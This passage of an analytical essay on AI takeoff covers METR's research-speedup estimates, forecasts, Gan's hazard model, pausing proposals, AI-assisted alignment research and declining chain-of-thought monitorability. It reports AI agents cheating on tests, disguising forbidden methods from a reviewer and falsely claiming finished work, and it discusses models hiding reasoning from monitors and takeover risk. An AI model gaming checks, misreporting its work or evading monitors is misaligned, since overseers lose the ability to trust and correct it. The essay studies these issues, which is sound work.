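| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

METR would not be surprised by any of these paces, so the labour speedup could be anywhere from about 2 to 25 times. The estimate also depends on how much computing power researchers have for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but a company can also give its researchers more chips for experiments. If Anthropic's researchers had twice as much computing power for experiments as the old trend would have given them, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take 4.5 times the labour instead of 9.

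Doubling the pace of AI research does not by itself amount to an intelligence explosion. At a steady double pace, the next two years would bring four years' worth of progress at the old rate, but if the pace doubled again every six months, they would bring about 15 years' worth. Cotra's simple extrapolation, which assumes that the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. It is not possible to tell from METR's public figure whether the acceleration is compounding, because the figure is an average over one year.

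### The forecasts that followed

Few forecasters had expected so large a speedup. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The AI Futures Project now derives a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, based on METR's estimates that the pace of progress has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the speedup. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group's published forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least that much by November 2026.

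In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts forward. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. They used six methods:

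| Method | Main assumption | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste | Progress keeps its recent pace but does not accelerate | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the labour speedup that staff report | Staff judge their own speedup correctly | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Automation follows its recent trend | Late 2027 |
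| Extend the growth in the speedup that each point on the capabilities index brings | Either staff reports are accurate, or there was no real automation a year ago | December 2027, or July 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson | AI can cause an explosion by improving software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | The model is right apart from its earlier settings | February 2027 (median) |

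The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems. Several of the methods use Anthropic's data, and the METR report was the biggest influence on the forecasters, so an error in these sources would shift most of the dates together. The last method also relies on runs that were very unlikely under the model. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.2-fold in May as well as 1.7-fold in November, the forecast moved later, because those runs usually had slower growth.

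The group doesn't yet know whether its model was wrong because of bad settings or mistakes in its structure. One leading explanation is that AI just short of an Automated Coder may greatly speed up research, even though a company couldn't yet do without its programmers. If so, the Automated Coder milestone is a poor guide to when acceleration begins. The group's new forecasts use a model that has just failed an important test, although its prediction was too low rather than too high.

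Christiano, who has joined OpenAI's board but was speaking in a personal capacity, gave a similar warning in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. He defines superintelligence as AI so much better than humans at almost everything that humans would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions that would slow them down. He also argued for pausing now.

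Other people expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November debate published by Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil and Christiano therefore disagree less about the near future than "2040" and "within a year" suggest, though Erdil's 20% covers about two years and Christiano's one in three covers only one. Neither thinks superintelligence in 2027 is more likely than not.

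Mowshowitz, who had expected something like METR's result, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date a lot, and says a plan should work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027. The February model listed in METR's *Notes* projected that AI would be doing 99% of AI research in about 2032.

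### Reasons for doubt

Researchers' own estimates of their speed are the weakest evidence. In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Models have improved enormously since, so the slowdown itself means little now, but the trial showed how badly people can judge AI's effect on their speed. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but the results were unreliable because many programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). The programmers AI helped most were probably the most likely to stay away, which would make its benefit look too small.

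Surveys can also measure the wrong thing. In a survey of AI users published in May, METR (2026) separated speed from value. If someone does a task ten times as fast with AI, but the task was not worth doing without it, the time saved overstates the gain. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's size and how Anthropic framed the questions. The reported twelvefold speedup is therefore weak support for Cotra's tenfold estimate, even though the numbers are close.

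Counts of finished work do not depend on anyone's impressions, but they measure quantity. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa tried to work out what the extra code means for research. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code, that they divide their time sensibly, and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest version, a researcher's output is:

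output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

Eight times as much code then gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much output. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5, mainly because AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code.

The same analysis tests the idea that the rest of a researcher's job is a bottleneck. Researchers used to spend half their time coding. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of thinking and planning, even an AI that wrote code instantly could at most double their output of code. Their output rose eightfold, so the bottleneck is not that strict. A slightly looser bottleneck could fit that increase only if AI made coding 114 times as fast and researchers now spent just 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa considers implausible.

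This reasoning fails if much of the new code is of little use to research. Kwa gives three ways that could happen:

- AI may use more lines to do the same job. In the early-2025 trial, programmers added perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for this reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4 and the researcher's speedup to about 2.
- People make things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a program to draw a diagram of a project's tasks.
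- Coding with AI can be fun, so researchers may do more of it than the work requires.

Kwa thinks that these effects are unlikely to bring the speedup below 2. Others at METR disagree with the analysis.

With Kwa's 2.5 as the labour speedup, Cotra's equations give an overall pace only 1.3 to 1.4 times the old one. That is at the bottom of METR's range and matches the estimate for all developers. METR's doubling is also an average over a year that includes the spring, when engineers produced all this code. The two estimates can both be right only if AI helps a great deal with work other than coding, researchers had more computing power for experiments, or part of the doubling came from something other than AI. Kwa accepts that AI probably helps with other work, but if it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the researcher's speedup would rise only from 2.8 to 3.2. In March, the median estimate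 among Anthropic's staff was that their output had risen fourfold, but a doubled pace would require a six- to ninefold rise.

METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, where a test or a known answer shows whether the AI succeeded. Research often has neither. Even in programming, METR found in March that maintainers of real software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests. A company could double its pace on well-specified tasks while its models improved more slowly at choosing what to study.

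A November test by Epoch AI gives some support to this doubt. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that the group gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models showed poor research taste. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

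The same test casts doubt on the Epoch AI index behind METR's estimate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on the index, but on real work Fable averaged 82% of the expected standard and Astra 65%, so the index misses differences that matter in practice. However, the test does not show that progress is slow. It measured public models once, without comparing them to models from a year earlier, and Fable's average was not far below the standard. Two Claude models also reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

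A new training method, rather than AI's help with research, could also explain the acceleration. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and traced it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before they answer. Developers released the first of these models in 2024, so METR's baseline period already includes about a year of progress from them. They might explain the speedup in 2024 and 2025, but they explain the later one less well.

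Commercial growth has not followed the benchmarks closely. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated in the spring that the combined revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth would have sped up even if neither company's did. Anthropic's growth has since slowed. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) gives its third-quarter revenue as $17 billion, up 47% on the previous quarter. That is still nearly fivefold a year, but revenue also depends on prices, competition and the supply of chips, so it is weak evidence of how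 fast research inside the company is moving.

The objections weaken the larger estimates most. A real speedup of 1.3 or 1.4 times fits nearly all the evidence, including Kwa's estimate. A doubling fits Anthropic's benchmark scores and recent statements, but it requires AI to do much more than write code. A tenfold labour speedup also requires Cotra's assumptions about experiments and diminishing returns to be roughly right.

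### Christiano's 2018 test

Under Christiano's 2018 test, METR's result does not refute the slow-takeoff view, because world output has not yet doubled within four years, let alone within one. Anthropic's revenue, at an annual rate of $68 billion, is less than 0.1% of world output.

If superintelligence arrives in 2027, though, there will be little time for the four-year doubling to come before the one-year doubling. Suppose output grew by 3% in both 2025 and 2026. To double over the four years from 2025 through 2028, it would have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028. If growth instead stayed near 3% in 2027 and output then doubled during 2028, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test, and his original forecast would be wrong.

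The same events in AI could also lead to the opposite result on the test. Laws, factories and construction might hold economic growth to about 20% a year until the early 2030s, even with superintelligence. Output would double over four years before it doubled in one, so the takeoff would count as slow under the test, even though AI had gone from expert level to superintelligence within months.

Christiano's reasons for expecting gradual progress have held up better than the economic prediction. In the example he gave in 2021, AI first doubles the pace of AI research, then doubles it again after six months and again after three more. Estimates of the speedup rose from "well short" of a doubling in April to about a doubling in October, which looks like the beginning of such a curve, at least at one company. But he also expected weaker AI to transform the economy before much stronger AI arrived,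 and weaker AI would hardly have time to do that in the third of cases where he now expects superintelligence within a year. Takeoff would then be continuous and fast, so people would see it coming but have only months to respond.

### Measurements that would decide

If METR's estimate marks the start of Christiano's curve, Anthropic's pace should reach about four times the old rate around April 2027, and eight times around July. The exact dates in his example were only illustrative, but several measurements over the next year could separate a compounding speedup from a single increase:

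| Measurement | If the speedup is compounding | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark scores, including unreleased models | The pace rises well above 2 during 2027 | It stays near 2 or falls back |
| The same trend for all developers | The figure rises from 1.4 to 2 or more | It stays near 1.4 |
| New research tasks, graded against the work of good employees | Models meet the standard, including in choosing what to study | They gain on benchmarks but keep failing here |
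| How researchers spend their time, and how much of their AI-written code proves useful | AI takes over planning and judgement as well as coding | People spend most of their time on work AI does badly |
| Public records of new discoveries and faster algorithms | Progress speeds up outside the companies' own tests | Only the internal scores speed up |

METR has already begun work on the last of these. It has examined whether discoveries in mathematics, computer security and algorithms are coming faster, and who contributes improvements to a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Kwa recommends that companies measure the value of their code as well as its length. They could also publish how much time their researchers spend on coding, which would show how much their other tasks limit them.

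Benchmarks may become less informative when they matter most. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once models score near the top of a test, it cannot show whether their progress is still accelerating. Grading research by hand takes more effort, but scores can keep rising as models improve, and the work is closer to what a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do.

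Economic growth figures would settle Christiano's test, but probably too late to be useful, because complete figures for 2027 will not appear until 2028. The earliest evidence will come from inside the companies, which can still withhold it. The forecasters also assume that nobody deliberately slows down. If companies did, slower progress in 2027 could show that the forecasters were wrong only if outsiders could tell how much of the slowdown was deliberate.

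## Whether extra time makes AI safer

Slowing AI down reduces the danger only if people use the extra time to learn something that protects them from later systems. If they learn nothing, they face the same danger later and spend longer living with AI that is already dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models both effects. Gan uses the model mainly to study how competition speeds companies up, but it also shows under what conditions delay helps.

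### Gan's hazard model

Gan's takeoff runs from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, so it ends before superintelligence. At full speed, it takes 18 months, with developers using 50% of their computing power to make AI more capable, 5% to research safety, and the rest to serve customers.

A catastrophe here means a catastrophic failure or a loss of control. Gan describes the danger as a hazard, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. It has two sources:

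- State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given ability in use. It builds up every month, even if nobody trains anything new.
- Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It builds up with each gain in ability, so a pause stops it.

Safety knowledge shrinks both. In words:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of ability × ability gained per month) × the fraction that safety knowledge leaves

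In symbols:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

F is ability, which rises from 0 to 1 during takeoff, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A month of safety research adds about 0.086 to S, so a year adds 1.03. Since e^(−1.03) is about 0.36, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of ability to about 36% of what it would have been. Two years cut it to about 13%.

Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff gives the cumulative hazard, H. The chance of catastrophe is then:

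P = 1 − e^(−H)

At full speed H is 1.39, which gives a 75% chance of catastrophe.

Suppose developers pause for a year at the start of takeoff, and their stock of chips stops growing too. Using the Automated Coder during that year adds only about 0.02 to H. The knowledge they gain reduces the hazard of the rest of takeoff from 1.39 to 0.49. H therefore totals 0.51, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 40%.

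A pause helps less if computing power keeps growing during it. Gan assumes that computing power normally doubles every six months, so after a year's pause developers would resume with four times as much, which would double their research speed. They would then complete the takeoff in about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause would delay its end by only about five months. In this case, Gan's equations put the chance of catastrophe at about 52%.

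Developers can also slow down throughout takeoff by giving capability research a smaller share of their computing power:

| Share for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Stretching takeoff from 18 to 69 months cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 6%. The chance falls to about 4% if developers coordinate their pace and raise the share for safety research from 5% to 25%. The slowest pace is close to a halt, because almost no computing power goes into making AI more capable.

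### When slowing down adds danger

An extra month of takeoff gives people more safety knowledge before AI reaches each new level of ability, but it also exposes them to the risks of each level for longer. At full speed in Gan's model, the extra month lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.108 through added knowledge and raises it by about 0.026 through longer exposure, a net reduction of about 0.08.

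If people learn nothing about safety, every extra month of exposure makes a catastrophe more likely. Delay also adds danger if the danger comes entirely from having systems in use and doesn't depend on how capable they are. In that case, knowledge makes each month safer than the last, but a longer takeoff still adds months of risk.

The table below uses an invented state hazard of 1% a month and no step hazard.

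| | Chance of catastrophe, 18 months | Chance of catastrophe, 69 months |
|---|---|---|
| People learn nothing about safety | 16% | 50% |
| People learn at Gan's rate | 9% | 11% |

A slower takeoff might prolong the misuse of existing models. If today's AI already helps criminals break into hospitals' computers, they would have more years to do it before better defences arrive.

State hazard does not always make delay harmful. In Gan's main case, it rises steeply as AI becomes more capable, so people who go slowly learn a lot before they reach the dangerous levels. Even when state hazard makes up three-quarters of the danger at full speed, the slowest course still lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7%.

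### What Gan assumes

Gan assumes the inputs rather than estimating them from data. The 18 months, the 75% and the value of safety research all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The project's forecasters judged that a system of outside risk assessments and government limits would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and Gan chose the rate of learning so that a one-year pause would have the same effect. The 36% a year therefore follows from that judgement and is not evidence for it.

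A lower starting risk doesn't reverse the conclusion. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the best common pace reduces it to 3.8%. But Gan adjusts the value of safety research to fit this case too, so the exercise doesn't test whether the research works.

The model also relies heavily on knowledge about weak systems carrying over to strong ones. In the 69-month takeoff, developers spend about 64 months in the first half of the range of ability and about five in the second half, where Gan places three-quarters of the danger in a full-speed takeoff. The second half takes three months at full speed, so the slower takeoff adds only about two months there. Nearly all of the extra learning therefore comes from the weaker systems.

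If everything people learn in the 49 extra months of the first half carries over, the later hazard falls to about 1.4% of its full-speed level, before allowing for longer exposure. If only a tenth carries over, the later hazard is still 65% of that level. The argument about the first critical try is largely about what fraction of the learning carries over.

Finally, Gan stops counting danger when takeoff ends, on the assumption that top-expert AI still under human control could help people align its successors. The results depend heavily on this assumption. By the end of a full-speed takeoff, state hazard alone has reached about 0.6 a month. If developers stopped there but kept using their systems and learning about safety at the same rate, Gan's equations imply that another 7 units of cumulative hazard would follow, making catastrophe almost certain. After the 69-month takeoff, only about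 0.09 would follow, and the overall chance of catastrophe would be about 14% instead of 6%.

Ending the count early therefore makes the fast course look much safer than it otherwise would. People who think control matters more than speed have a deeper objection, which is that the worst danger may come after top-expert AI arrives. This could happen if an AI successfully hides its aims or if institutions gradually stop needing people, and the safety research done by then might not have reduced the danger at all.

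### AI as an alignment researcher

Gan keeps the rate of safety learning constant. If AI can do alignment research, the rate should rise as AI improves, and people could learn more in a month with a very capable system than in a month with a weak one.

By 2025, AI was already helping to test other AI. Petri, an auditing tool released that year, simulates situations that might lead a model to misbehave and examines how it responds. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, went further and had AI agents look for remedies. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and reward hacking, and assigned five agents to each. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked for up to 48 hours. Each attempt went as follows:

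1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then proposed a way to train the failure out of a small, publicly available model.
2. Another copy of Claude checked the agent's code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests, and rejected it if the model had become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
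5. The agent shared its result, and all five agents could build on it.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The models were still well short of perfectly safe. In comparison runs on flattery, the full system closed 23% to 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

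Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it. In a more informative comparison among agents only, those that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction. This suggests that people contributed little to this narrow task beyond choosing the failures and the tests.

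In the experiment closest to a real hand-off, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought Opus's alignment score to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. One generation of AI can therefore do useful work on aligning the next, at least where a test can measure the result.

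Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and excluded them. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer, for example by disguising a forbidden method. None of the eight reached the top three on its leaderboard. A system that tried harder to deceive people might have done better without anyone noticing.

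These results make it more plausible that safety knowledge will grow faster as AI improves. They do not give a number to replace Gan's, because a better score on a deception test is not the same as a lower chance of catastrophe. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements persist after long further training on other tasks. They warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. An agent can test hundreds of remedies when each test takes half an hour, but some failures may appear only when a model works for days, so each test of a remedy for them would take days too.

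Safeguards against misuse have also improved. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers once needed minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules. With the next generation of models, they needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. This is real progress in resisting people who want to misuse AI, but it provides little evidence about whether people could control an AI with aims of its own.

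### Research that only looks right

More research does not always produce more knowledge, because even an honest AI can make mistakes that its human judges miss. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) point out that this is a bigger problem for alignment than for capability. Developers can usually measure the capability they want to improve, but alignment researchers have to infer from indirect tests what a powerful system would do with a real chance to cause harm.

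Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest the next model is not scheming. If each paper alone would halve the odds of scheming, ten independent papers would cut them about a thousandfold. But if the papers all depend on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they may not cut the odds at all. AI can write ten such papers much faster than people can, so during a delay developers might become confident faster than their AI becomes safe.

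Existing models misreport their work on hard tasks. When developers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible programming tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of cases. People catch many of these errors easily today because a program either works or doesn't, but an unjustified conclusion about a future model's motives is much harder to catch.

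In most sciences, experiments eventually expose such mistakes. In alignment, the experiment that exposes a mistake might be the release of a dangerous system. Extra time helps here if people spend it looking for errors as well as producing more results.

### Monitoring gets harder as models improve

Some safety methods also stop working. In May 2026, AISI published a study, based on interviews with 25 experts, of how people's ability to oversee AI might weaken (*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). The institute then tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a model doing something undesirable. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected, based on AISI's tests of frontier models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are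 becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that developers need good oversight all the more because they have not solved alignment.

OpenAI has become less optimistic about the same problem. In March, its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little control over what they wrote in their visible reasoning. This was reassuring, because a model that cannot control its reasoning will find it hard to hide a plan from people who read it.

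By November the outlook was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that could defeat a monitor. One is solving problems without writing out any reasoning. Models get better at this as initial training improves their text prediction, and some design changes also help. The other is controlling what the written reasoning contains, which can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text from other models. Neither ability perfectly measures how hard a model is to monitor, but OpenAI concludes that scaling models up will make them harder to monitor through their reasoning.

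Researchers may be able to reverse some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries more information about the answer it goes on to give. The training doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to fool one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning other training had made harder to monitor, and all three became easier to monitor again. It also made monitors better at predicting unsafe answers from models that had not been damaged in this way. The results are promising, but they don't show that the method can offset the losses OpenAI expects in much larger models.

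In Gan's model, safety knowledge never goes out of date, so losses of this kind don't occur. But adding them does not necessarily weaken the case for delay. If the rise in ability during takeoff destroyed one unit of safety knowledge, regardless of the takeoff's speed, the 18-month takeoff would end with 0.55 units instead of 1.55, and the 69-month one with 4.94 instead of 5.94. Both would be more dangerous, but the slower takeoff would still end with about 4.4 units more than the faster one.

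The OpenAI results fit this picture fairly well, because they link the loss to larger and differently trained models rather than to the passage of time. Pausing capability gains should therefore prevent most further loss. A slowdown would help less if developers used the extra months to adopt designs that make less of a model's reasoning visible.

### Whether ten years would be enough

The AI Futures Project proposes a five-year pause in its Plan A. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume in 2040. During the pause, developers could work on alignment with the help of AI about as capable as the best people.

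In an online discussion, Shlegeris considered a pause twice as long. He understands Yudkowsky to believe that people would still be doomed if they had ten years to use AGI to work out how to align superintelligence. Shlegeris disagrees, and thinks many of their other disagreements stem from this one. If ten years of help from AGI would not be enough, aligning superintelligence must require something extraordinary.

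Another participant thought this overstated Yudkowsky's position, and that he would still bet on failure but consider success noticeably more likely than without the pause. The participant gave two reasons for the remaining pessimism. Yudkowsky doubts that researchers would do the work needed to keep AGI safely under control for so long. He also thinks alignment requires a kind of "technical philosophy" that AI companies are not pursuing, and that ten years would be a short time for it even with a lot of careful help from AI. The participant was about 60% confident that some such work is necessary, that people can hand only part of it to AI, and that it needs many consecutive years.

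Shlegeris's greater optimism fits the argument that people may be able either to study plotting in weak AI or to get help from very capable AI that does not yet plot. A ten-year pause would give them time to do either. It would also remove the pressure of a fast takeoff, since no stronger system would arrive while they were still checking the last result.

Gan's model cannot settle this, because it takes Shlegeris's side by assumption. At the model's rate of learning, ten years of safety research would cut the hazard to about a thirty-thousandth of its former level. To represent Yudkowsky's view, suppose that a share u of the full-speed hazard comes from problems that this research never touches. However long the delay, the chance of catastrophe then cannot fall below:

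1 − 0.25^u

If u is 10%, delay can lower the chance to 13% at best. If u is 50%, delay can lower it only to 50%, and if u is 100%, the chance stays at 75%. On this account, Shlegeris thinks that u is small and Yudkowsky thinks that it is close to 100%. MIRI's wish for a delay of generations is still consistent with a high u, because people might eventually find a different kind of research that does reach those problems.

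The disagreement about u matters less to the decision than it might seem. A participant who thought humanity would ideally spend a thousand years on alignment didn't find it very reassuring to have ten years instead of three. The reply was that a ten-year pause could still be by far the best option, depending on how likely it is to succeed. Even if there is a 15% chance that alignment needs an enormous amount of time, extra effort may do the most good in the other 85% of cases.

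Several results could change either side's view. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents the notes and code from research projects completed after the agents' training cutoff, then comparing their progress with that of the original researchers. The best test of whether AI can help with technical philosophy would be projects in which researchers had to find the right concepts as well as run the right experiments. If agents reliably reached the right conclusions, Shlegeris's position would be stronger. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having one team use AI to hide errors in a body of research while another uses AI to find them. If the errors kept going undetected, ten years of AI research could leave people more confident but no safer, and Shlegeris should expect less from a pause.

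Yudkowsky's view depends more on surprises between one generation of AI and the next. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict each generation's failures from what people knew about the previous one. If such forecasts caught nearly every new failure for several generations in a row, the claim that surprises will eventually defeat every safety method would be harder to defend. If the forecasts kept missing new failures despite more time and better AI help, that would suggest too little knowledge carries over between generations for even a long pause to be enough.

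If the forecasts in such a test proved accurate, Yudkowsky would probably shift his view less than Shlegeris would if they proved wrong. Every AI generation tested would be too weak to take over, and Yudkowsky expects the fatal surprise to come from the first generation strong enough to do so.

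## Whether takeoff can be slowed on purpose

A ten-year pause can help only if someone can make it happen. The forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 assume that companies keep working at full speed, so those forecasts depend on people's decisions as well as technology. In Gan's model, the same takeoff lasts 18 months if companies race and 69 months if they all follow a common rule. Takeoff speed is therefore partly a choice, but no single company or government can make it alone.

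### The proposals of 2026

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In a statement of support, OpenAI said it expected that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

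Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying that year's models to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that today's models can teach researchers much more. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, and he proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

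*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turns this into an outline for legislation. Its most specific limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) says this period could grow over time. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed its next large training run from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment.

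Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day, November 30. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safeguards improved and as people became more capable.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* relies on a treaty to slow takeoff. Others, including PauseAI US and MIRI, want a complete halt. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he argues that the driver should stop, and that Amodei has offered to slow to about 85.

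| Proposal | What it would limit | How people would check |
|---|---|---|
| July letter | Nothing yet | Governments would support work on the necessary tools |
| Amodei, September | The rate of progress, by agreement | Evaluators inside each company |
| Amodei, November | How soon a new model helps build the next; the government could also block risky training | Evaluators, mandatory risk assessments, outside tests and audits |
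| Altman and Brockman | How far AI may exceed human ability | Perplexity and other measurements |
| Plan A | All frontier development in the US and China from 2035 to 2040 | Inspectors count chips and audit data centres |
| Full halt | All frontier development, indefinitely | Probably much the same inspections as Plan A |

The waiting period, which Amodei compares to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction, would slow takeoff only a little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. They found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. The delays are short because researchers keep working during each wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The longest wait Amodei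 suggests is also shorter than the 15 weeks between the first stray message in the Hugging Face case and OpenAI's new monitoring rules.

Plan A would gain five years, but its pause would start eight years after the AI Futures Project's own forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, so something else would have to hold AI back until the pause began.

### Whether perplexity can serve as the limit

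A limit on ability needs a way to measure ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, then:

loss = the average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to 1/4, the perplexity falls to 4, so lower perplexity is better.

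Perplexity has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks have become useless, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power would not account for. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers it to a computing limit for that reason.

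Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers it an excellent research tool but a flawed limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes three objections:

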